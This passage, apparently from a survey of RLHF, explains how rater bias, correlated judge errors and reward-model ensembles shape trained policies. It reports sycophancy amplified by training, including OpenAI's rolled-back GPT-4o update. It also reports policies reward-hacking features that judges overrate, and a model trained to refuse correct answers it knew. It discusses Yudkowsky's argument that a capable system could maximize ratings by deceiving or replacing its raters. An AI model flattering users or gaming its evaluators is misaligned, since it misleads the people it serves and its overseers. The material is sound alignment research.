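To test this, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on *M* comparisons, with *M* ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the *n*, up to 8,192, at which best-of-*n* sampling gave the highest true reward. For the smallest proxies, a straight line in √(ln *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. A line in ln *M* explained 99.0%, so the diminishing returns are more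 certain than the exact formula. If the gain is proportional to √(ln *M*), going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by 11%.

The trend persisted when Aouad and colleagues made the labels noisy, so that 33.6% of them differed from the clean ones. They drew this noise once and kept it fixed throughout training, as happens with a rater's mistake in practice. They added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the experiment can't show what more labels on the same prompts would do. The labels again came from the true reward, and the theory has not yet been tested with human raters.

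Which answers the raters compare also matters. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training with simulated labels. In each round they collected new comparisons of the latest policy's answers, retrained the reward model and optimized a policy against it. After one round, strong optimization pushed the true reward below its starting level. By the fourth round, the true reward stayed above that level, even when the reward model trained only on the newest comparisons. That dataset was no larger than the first, so the improvement came from labelling the kinds of answers that optimization produces.

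Pooling the comparisons from all four rounds worked even better, but the gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

A study of human preferences on a much larger scale shows that estimation error can itself be systematic. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using users' votes as labels. With more data, the models became steadily better at spotting answers that contained planted errors or missed the question, but not at predicting the subjective preferences of other groups of raters, perhaps because those raters liked a different style.

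The voters favoured longer answers, and the reward models had an even stronger bias towards them. Early in training, the models were right on 82% of the pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one had won. Accuracy on pairs won by the shorter answer then rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, while accuracy on the other pairs stayed about the same. A reward model trained on too little data therefore exaggerates the voters' preference for longer answers. More labels reduced the exaggeration but did not remove the preference from the data.

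## What a reward model learns from unlimited biased labels

With unlimited labels, a large enough reward model would have no estimation error. With unlimited rollouts as well, rater bias would be the only error left. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this limiting case. It assumes that the raters' choice probabilities are known, that the reward model can give any answer any score, and that training reaches the best policy under a KL penalty. The paper studies sycophancy, which it defines as endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed.

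### How a preference for agreement enters the reward

One of their prompts asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and the user adds that the answer is probably yes. Some answers agree with the user and others correct the mistake. Only mixed pairs, with one answer of each kind, show how the two groups should score relative to each other. Comparing two agreeing answers or two corrections does not.

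Let *P* be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer *y*<sub>1</sub> to the correction *y*<sub>0</sub>. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds of that choice, over agreeing answers and corrections drawn from the starting model:

$$B_{\mathrm{BT}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1-P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right]$$

The mean reward gap is the average learned score of the agreeing answers minus that of the corrections:

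$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1}\big[\hat r(x,y_1)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y_0}\big[\hat r(x,y_0)\big]$$

Suppose the raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model reproduces their choice probabilities exactly. The log-odds function is the inverse of σ, so the difference between the model's rewards for any two answers must equal the log-odds of the raters' choice. More labels wouldn't change this difference, because the model has already learned everything the labels contain.

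Real choices never fit the formula perfectly, so Shapira and colleagues also prove a looser version. Let ε be the average gap between the true and fitted probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose that all these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

$$\Delta(x) \ge B_{\mathrm{BT}}(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

With probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and an average misfit of 0.02, any bias above 0.22 will always produce a reward gap in favour of agreement. A smaller bias might not produce one. In a constructed case with four answers, a bias of 0.316 goes with a gap of −0.066.

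Agreeing answers can win most comparisons against corrections and still have negative average log-odds of winning, because a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of mixed pairs, but its average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or about −0.09.

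### How training turns the gap into behaviour

Earlier sections weighted the KL penalty by β. Shapira and colleagues use the inverse, an optimization strength written here as κ = 1/β, so a larger κ means more pressure towards high scores. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by *e*<sup>κ*r*</sup>, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

Let *g*(*x*, *y*) be any measure of behaviour, such as 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects. Their covariance theorem gives its change between the starting model and the trained policy π<sub>κ</sub>:

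$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\kappa}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\ e^{\kappa r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\kappa r}\big]}$$

In words, training makes a behaviour more common exactly when that behaviour goes together with a high exponential weight among the answers that the starting model already gives. Under weak optimization, the right-hand side is close to κ times the ordinary covariance between the behaviour and the reward. For agreement, with a starting share *p*, this becomes

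$$\text{change in agreement} \approx \kappa\,p(1-p)\,\Delta(x)$$

The sign of the mean reward gap therefore determines whether weak optimization raises or lowers agreement. A model that almost never agrees with a false claim changes little at first, because the factor *p*(1 − *p*) is small.

Under strong optimization, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring answers, so the sign of the mean gap can wrongly predict whether training increases agreement. In the example with the fawning answers, the mean gap is negative, and very weak training reduces agreement. But above a strength of about 0.1, training increases it, because the policy drops the fawning answers and keeps the agreeing answers that raters narrowly preferred. Strong training can also reduce agreement despite a positive mean gap, if a few corrections score far above everything else.

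Best-of-*n* sampling follows a similar rule. If *U*(*y*) is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than *y*, the change in behaviour is

$$n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\ U^{\,n-1}\big)$$

Only the ranking of the answers matters here. If every agreeing answer scored slightly above every correction, the winner would agree whenever at least one of the *n* answers did. If each answer had a 20% chance of agreeing, the winner would agree 89% of the time at *n* = 10, whether raters preferred agreement 51% or 99% of the time.

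### Raters who prefer agreement 60% of the time

Suppose that raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of mixed pairs, that all agreeing answers are equally appealing, and that all corrections are too. The learned gap is then log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. With *M* independent comparisons of this kind, its standard error is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{M \times 0.6 \times 0.4}}$$

The starting model agrees with the user's mistake 20% of the time, so its odds of agreeing are 0.25. Training at strength 5 (β = 0.2) multiplies the odds by *e*<sup>5 × 0.405</sup>, or 7.6. The new odds are 1.9, so the trained policy agrees about 65% of the time. The table shows 95% intervals for this outcome, based on sampling error in the labels.

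| Comparisons | Standard error of the gap | Learned gap | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.81 | 20% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.28 to 0.53 | 50% to 78% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.37 to 0.45 | 61% to 70% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.40 to 0.41 | 65% to 66% |

More labels make the result more predictable without making it better. They also make it less likely that random variation in the labels will outweigh their bias. With 10 comparisons, there is a 17% chance that the correction wins more often and the reward model learns to prefer it. With 100, that chance is below 2%.

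Changing the raters would have a much larger effect. The same training would raise agreement to 41% if raters preferred agreement 55% of the time, and lower it to 3% if they preferred the correction 60% of the time.

The strength of optimization matters as much as the bias. Agreement rises only to 27% at strength 1 but reaches 94% at strength 10. If the starting model agrees just 0.1% of the time, strength 5 looks safe because agreement rises only to 0.8%, but at strength 20 it would reach 77%. A developer can therefore limit the damage by training less, but the model then also learns less from the part of the reward that is right.

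### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested whether such gaps occur in practice by adding user pressure to factual questions from an existing sycophancy test. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the user asked whether the model was sure of its first answer. The researchers generated 128 answers to each prompt, instructing the model to support the user in 64 and correct the user in the other 64. They then scored all the answers with public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each trained on human comparisons.

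Corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of them. That share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user questioned the model's first answer.

They next used best-of-*n* sampling on a different model, which was not instructed to agree with or correct the user. As *n* grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative one, as the theory predicts. They used the same reward model to measure the gap and select the answers, so the test mainly shows that a gap measured on instructed answers carries over to ordinary ones. An existing open-source model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the model it started from.

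The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the raters. A reward model with 0.4 billion parameters may lack the knowledge to identify the true answer, and better labels would not supply it. The instructions to agree or correct may also have changed the style of the answers. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or warmth, and they note that a preference for encouraging answers could explain part of the gap.

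There is separate evidence that raters contribute to the bias. Shapira and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may find agreement more supportive or may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but nobody has yet tested this.

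The same calculation applies to other biases. With WebGPT's gap of 0.23 in favour of longer answers, training at strength 5 would raise the share of long answers from 50% to 76%. Shapira and colleagues also warn that reward models may favour assertive answers with fewer hedges, whether or not they are accurate.

### Feedback from ChatGPT's users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

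The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had limited sycophancy. It believes the user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

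The checks before release did not stop it. Automated evaluations looked good, and an A/B test suggested that the small share of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' doubts and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began fully restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

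ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a shortage of feedback is an unlikely explanation. Adding more people to the A/B test could not have corrected the bias, because they would have been the same kind of user giving the same kind of immediate reaction. A larger test would have measured more precisely how much users liked the model. The testers noticed something because they judged the model by a different standard.

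The episode is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and did not report how many ratings it used, how heavily it weighted them, or how the model would have behaved after the same update without them.

### Whether rater error is survivable

GPT-4o's users noticed the problem within days, and OpenAI could undo it. In item 20 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the same kind of error would be fatal in a powerful enough system. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of such systems. His argument has four steps:

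1. Human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors".
2. The best explanation of their ratings therefore predicts the errors too, so a system that learns faithfully from ratings learns the errors.
3. A system that maximizes the predicted ratings seeks out the cases that raters overrate.
4. If the system learns and maximizes the ratings perfectly, the raters die.

In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue by Zack M. Davis, the optimist Simplicia replies that the argument sounds plausible as philosophy, but she can't reconcile it with the evidence that neural networks learn well from very bad labels. She asks why biased ratings wouldn't just reduce performance slightly. She admits that the evidence may come from a setting too different to settle the question.

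In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on standard datasets after adding wrong labels. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a network trained with 100 random labels for every reliable one still recognized more than 90% of new digits. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs, accuracy stayed above 85% with 10 random labels for every reliable one.

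Averaging explains much of this. With 20 random labels per reliable one, about two of the 20 are correct by chance, so an image of a 3 is labeled 3 about 14% of the time and each other digit about 10% of the time. Most labels are wrong, but the correct one is still the most common, and the network learns it given enough data. Noisier labels require more data. To reach 90% accuracy, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 reliable labels when there were 10 random ones for each, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

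Rolnick and colleagues also tried noise that favoured particular wrong digits, which is closer to a human bias. Networks tolerated this too, but only while the correct label was at least slightly more common than any wrong label. When the most common wrong label became as common as the correct one, accuracy dropped to roughly 50%, about what choosing at random between the two would give.

The rejoinder to Simplicia starts from this condition. In the experiments, no wrong label was ever more common than the right one. If one had been, the network would have learned it, because that best predicts the data. This condition corresponds to a positive *J* for a verifier. In a comparison of two answers, it means raters choose the better one more than half the time. If they prefer a worse but more agreeable answer 60% of the time, the condition fails, and the label-noise results predict that the reward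 model will rank the answers wrongly.

The noise in these experiments also depended only on the digit, not on the particular image. Errors in biased ratings would depend on the image too. For example, a rater might read every slanted 1 as a 7, and extra labels from that rater would repeat the mistake.

Each side is right about a different kind of error. Suppose a bias lowers the share of raters who choose the better answer from 90% to 60%. The learned reward gap shrinks from 2.2 to 0.41 but stays positive, so the reward model still ranks the pair correctly, and more labels help it do so. Simplicia's reply holds for such pairs. When the bias pushes the share below half, Yudkowsky's second step holds, and it holds more exactly as the number of labels grows.

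Training a policy can also turn a harmless bias into one that changes which answer scores higher. If the worse answer gets a 0.3-point bonus for length, it still loses to an answer that is 1 point better. But the policy can keep making its answers longer until the bonus exceeds the difference in quality. A digit classifier doesn't cause this kind of shift, because its predictions don't affect which digits it sees.

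The measurements of length and agreement support the claim that raters make predictable errors. The theorems of Shapira and colleagues support the claim that a reward model learns these errors, at least when it has many labels and large capacity. The earlier experiments with exploitable verifiers support the third step, but only for overrated answers that the policy already produces. Yudkowsky's conclusion, however, assumes perfect maximization.

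None of this evidence bears directly on the last step, which requires that some action would both earn a high score from raters and kill them, and that the system can find that action and carry it out. Yudkowsky defends this step in item 18 of the same list, where he argues that a capable system could also earn a high reward by deceiving or replacing the people who give it. Results from digit classifiers and flattering chatbots can neither rule this out nor show that it will happen. Simplicia's question about a small loss of performance therefore has only a partial answer. The loss can be large and permanent, but whether it is fatal depends on the system's abilities and what it has access to, which the labels do not determine.

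### Raters who truly disagree

A reward model can also misrepresent raters who make no mistakes. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a company whose chatbot helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This change benefits most customers slightly, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

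Siththaranjan and colleagues call the customer's income "hidden context", information that affects the feedback but never reaches the reward model. Because the model gives each answer a single score, it has to combine the groups' preferences, and the loss function determines how.

Suppose 80% of customers prefer the other content by 1 point on the Bradley-Terry scale, and 20% prefer the grant information by 6 points. On average, customers prefer the grant information by 0.4 points. But those with a 6-point preference choose it 99.8% of the time, hardly more than the 95% for a 3-point preference. Overall, customers choose the grant information only 41% of the time, so the reward model scores it 0.34 points lower than the other content.

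In general, if *L* is one person's preference for the first answer over the second, unlimited comparisons of the pair give

$$\text{learned gap} = \sigma^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}[\sigma(L)]\big), \qquad \text{average preference} = \mathbb{E}[L]$$

These are equal when everyone has the same preference, but can differ in size and even sign when people's preferences differ. Adding more customers from the same population would only make the learned gap of −0.34 more precise. An average can also hide how many people are worse off, so even the right average would not settle what the company should do.

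With more than two answers, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs rank the answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of answers, and the Borda count is an answer's average chance of beating another one. The ranking therefore depends on which other answers the developer put in the dataset. Raters also have a reason to lie, since they can help a favourite answer win by exaggerating their dislike of its main rival.

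A reward model can also fail to fit the majority's preferences. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. A Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, however many comparisons it trains on.

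Developers can create hidden context themselves. In one part of Anthropic's public preference dataset, raters chose the more helpful answer, and in another they chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model on both parts, but had it predict a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. They could use these ranges to find where the two aims conflicted. Judging each answer by a score near the low end of its range also made the model much less likely to prefer harmful answers when prompts were designed to get round safeguards.

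Later work has studied what kind of data would represent the raters better. *MiCRo* (2025) replaces the single reward with several, one for each group of raters, and adjusts the mix to the context. But *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, reports a proof that the types of rater present cannot be identified from pairwise comparisons, only from rankings of three or more answers. InstructGPT's raters ranked up to nine answers at a time, but its training loss split the rankings into pairs, which discarded the information about which choices came from the same ranking.

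The number of comparisons from each person matters too. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a proof that when each person makes only one comparison, no method can recover the population's average preference, however many people take part. Repeated comparisons from each person might make this possible, even with fewer people.

Another approach records how long each choice takes. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a standard model of decision-making in which people with strong preferences decide faster. Under that model, a weighted average of response times gives an unbiased estimate of the average preference, even from anonymous raters. In the college example, the few students who need the grant would choose it quickly, and their speed would show how strongly they feel, which their choices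 alone do not. The estimate depends on the model being accurate, though, and a rater may also decide quickly out of boredom.

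## Averaging several raters, judges or reward models

A developer can collect several verdicts on each comparison instead of labelling more comparisons. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when the majority of a group is more reliable than its members. His jury theorem assumes that each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and that members err independently, so that one person's mistake on a question doesn't make the next person's more likely. The majority's accuracy then rises with the size of the group and approaches 100%. If each rater picks the better of two answers 60% of the time, a majority of 11 raters picks it 75% of the time and a majority of 101 does so 98% of the time.

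When raters are more often wrong than right, adding more of them makes the majority vote less accurate. If each rater picks the better answer only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 picks it 2% of the time. This applies to the raters who preferred agreement to correction in 60% of mixed pairs.

Majority labels can even amplify the raters' bias, because they discard the evidence that the raters were divided. A reward model trained on the separate verdicts learns a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of agreement. If the developer replaces each set of 101 verdicts with one majority label, agreement wins 98% of the pairs and the gap grows to about 3.9. Training that would raise agreement from 20% to 65% with the separate verdicts would raise it to almost 100% with the majority labels.

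The first premise has to hold for each question, not just on average. Suppose each rater is right 95% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, or 80% of the time overall. A majority vote of 101 such raters gets nearly all of the first group right and nearly all of the second group wrong, so it is also right 80% of the time, no better than a single rater.

### Correlated errors and effective votes

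The second premise can fail by degrees. Suppose *n* evaluators score an answer, each with an error of variance σ², and any two of their errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error combines *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{n^2}\big[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\big] = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

More evaluators shrink the second term and leave the first alone. Independent evaluators would have an average error of variance σ²/*n*, so the panel is worth as many independent votes as

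$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The survey statistician Leslie Kish used this correction for samples in which people from the same neighbourhood give similar answers. A panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent votes.

| Correlation ρ | 3 evaluators | 9 evaluators | 100 evaluators | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
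| 0.44 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

The formula covers only how errors vary around their own average. If that average is *b* instead of zero, the mean squared error is

$$b^2 + \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

A shared random error belongs in the second term. For example, faulty rating software might cut off the ends of random answers. Everyone who sees a cut answer misjudges it, but over many comparisons the fault helps good and bad answers equally often. A shared preference for long answers belongs in *b*. The raters' other errors can still be independent, in which case ρ is zero and a panel of 100 counts as 100 independent votes in the formula, even though all 100 are biased in the same direction.

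### Nine judges worth about two votes

Developers often use language models as judges, and some combine models from several companies, hoping their mistakes will differ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had also chosen a label, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

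Kohli recorded which questions each judge got wrong, computed the correlation between these records for all 36 pairs of judges, and put the average into Kish's formula. The average correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.44 and the panel was equivalent to 1.99 independent votes. In the main test, the first five judges alone were equivalent to 1.96 independent votes.

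The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the main questions, while its best member alone was right on 71.8%. Kohli simulated independent judges with the same individual error patterns, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. On RewardBench, the best judge beat the panel, 95.5% to 92.7%. Even when all nine judges agreed in the main test, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Choosing judges from different companies did little to help. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, or by error rates estimated from their votes, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Newer models have since surpassed all nine judges, and their errors may overlap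 either more or less than those of the judges tested.

The correlation in this study is calculated across questions, so it also reflects biases that affect only some of them. In the example with 95% and 20% accuracy, the raters err independently on any given question, but their errors have a correlation of 0.56 across questions because they all do badly on the same fifth of them. An effective vote count of two can therefore be a sign of shared bias as well as shared random error. Differences in how hard people found the questions, measured by how much the human labels disagreed, explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall in the main test.

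### What a panel's disagreement can reveal

A developer might hope to spot a panel's mistakes from its disagreements. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why this works for only some of them. They split each judge's error on an answer into a part *c* that all judges share and a part *u* of the judge's own. For *n* judges,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{n}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

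where disagreement is the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean. It depends only on *u*, the part that averaging reduces anyway. Judges who disagree a lot may have an accurate average, and judges who agree may all be wrong.

No analysis of the scores alone can remove an error that all the judges share. If an answer's true quality were higher by some amount *h* and every judge's error were lower by *h*, all the scores would be the same. The developer therefore can't tell from the scores whether an answer is good or every judge overrates it by the same amount, and needs some outside measure of quality.

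Shared errors matter more when a policy searches for high scores. In the earlier example of 100 equally good answers with independent errors, a single judge overrated the highest-scoring answer by 2.51 standard deviations on average. Averaging nine judges with independent errors would cut this to 0.84. If the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.44, averaging nine would cut it only to 1.78, and adding more judges could not bring it below 1.66.

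### Raters who work under the same conditions

People's errors seem to overlap less than those of language models. Kohli estimates that ten human labels per question are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. This may understate how much people's errors overlap, because the human majority defines the correct answer in these datasets, so a mistake that most annotators share does not count as a mistake.

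Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that working conditions could lead raters to make similar errors. Companies hire many raters through a few vendors, and people at the same vendor may share schedules, instructions and a stream of distressing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that raters under such strain come to prefer answers offering immediate and unconditional emotional support.

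Correlation between raters makes their average preference less precise. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their average is about as precise as that of 48 independent raters. Hiring more groups would improve the precision. Bias shifts the average itself, whatever the correlation. If 20% of the labels come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the supportive answer, the overall preference for that answer rises by 3 points. Starting from an even split, a reward model would learn to score the supportive answer 0.12 higher than the alternative. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.2, that gap multiplies the odds of the supportive answer by 1.8.

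Checking whether raters agree could miss such a shift, because people in the same state tend to agree. Testing on held-out labels from the same raters would also miss it.

The paper offers a hypothesis and a framework for auditing, but no data from raters, and its numbers are only illustrative. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters, and the evidence that annotation work causes psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation. A direct test would check whether raters' preferences drift as they see more distressing material, but this requires records that companies keep private. Outsiders can measure how emotionally supportive a trained model's answers are, but that would not show that the raters' state caused it.

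### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can also average reward models. In an early test, Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same simulated labels with different random seeds. They compared using the mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. With best-of-*n* sampling, ensembles raised the final true reward by up to about 30% over a single reward model when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were flipped.

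When labels were flipped, the mean did not prevent overoptimization, but the two more cautious rules did. One model that badly overrates an answer can raise the mean, but the lowest score stays low as long as at least one model scores the answer correctly. With PPO, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

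However, the simulated raters in these experiments had no bias. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each copy. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in the final training.

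Ensembles helped more when their members were pretrained separately. When the largest reward models were used to pick the best of several summaries, the chosen summary beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with one whose members were pretrained separately. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' errors.

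The policy still learned to exploit features that every reward model in the ensemble overrated. In a dialogue task, about 8% of the human-rated answers were lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, although raters had preferred only slightly longer ones. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Taking the lowest score can't prevent this, because even the lowest score is too high when all the models make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves to answers so unlike the training data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

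A later theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens as an ensemble of *n* reward models grows. It treats the models as independent draws from one training process, whose average reward model is *r̄*. As *n* increases, the policy that maximizes the ensemble's average reward under a KL penalty earns an expected true reward closer to what optimizing *r̄* under the same penalty would give. The difference shrinks like 1/√*n*. If *r̄* equals the true reward, the ensemble therefore approaches the best possible result, but if the training process is biased, it approaches the policy that this bias produces. The theorem requires bounded rewards, and the paper did not test it with ensembles.

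### Training against a panel of judges

Two experiments in 2026 trained policies on the combined judgments of different language models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, the reward was the average score from four models by different developers, one of which was the policy itself. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, and accuracy on grade-school math rose at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

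Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, traced a shared error from the judges to the policy. They trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer the judges accepted earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. The judges saw no reference answers and tended to accept too many answers, so Yue and Vance made them stricter until they accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

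At that setting the judges doubted correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The 750 training questions included twelve such capitals that Llama-3.1-8B could already name, and one judge rejected eleven of its answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the former capitals it could name before, on held-out questions. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name, so training had not erased them.

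A majority vote of five equally strict judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and models trained on that vote refused 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. The judges made too many of the same mistakes. When one of four judges rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. Strictness alone explained only part of the damage. Models trained with an answer key, plus enough random rejections to make them abstain equally often, refused 19% and 50% of the capitals they had known.

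### A model that votes on its own answers

Some developers use the policy's own answers instead of outside judges to set the reward. The policy writes a group of answers to each question, the training software treats the most common final answer as correct, and every answer that matches it earns a reward of 1. The samples are like a jury drawn from one model. They are independent once the question and the model are fixed, but they may not be accurate enough for the vote to work. With many possible answers, the right one has to be more common than any single wrong one.

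Suppose the policy gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. The right answer will outnumber that wrong answer by chance about a quarter of the time with 16 samples, but almost never with 1,000.

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, work out the reward error. Let *p*<sub>m</sub> be the share of samples with the majority answer and *p*<sub>t</sub> the share with the right one. If the majority is right, every reward is correct. If it is wrong, every majority answer earns 1 instead of 0 and every right answer earns 0 instead of 1, so the share of wrong rewards is

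$$p_m + p_t$$

If 10 of 16 samples give the same wrong answer and 4 give the right one, 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong. If 15 samples give the same wrong answer and one gives the right one, every reward is wrong. In both cases, the update makes the wrong answer more common, and so more likely to win the next vote.

A softer rule rewards each answer by its share of the vote. In the example with 10 wrong and 4 right answers, this lowers the average error from 0.88 to 0.59. But it gives right answers less than full credit when the majority is right, and models trained with it performed worse than models trained on majority votes.

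Tan and colleagues propose training two copies of the policy on different questions and pooling their answers. When the copies agree confidently, the reward is close to a majority vote, and otherwise it is closer to the softer rule. The method also selects which answers to train on, so that a doubtful majority gets less weight, and merges the copies into one model at the end. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six sets of competition-style math problems.

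| Training reward | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Softer rule | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Own majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Best earlier self-rewarding method | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| Two copies, pooled | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Checked against correct answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

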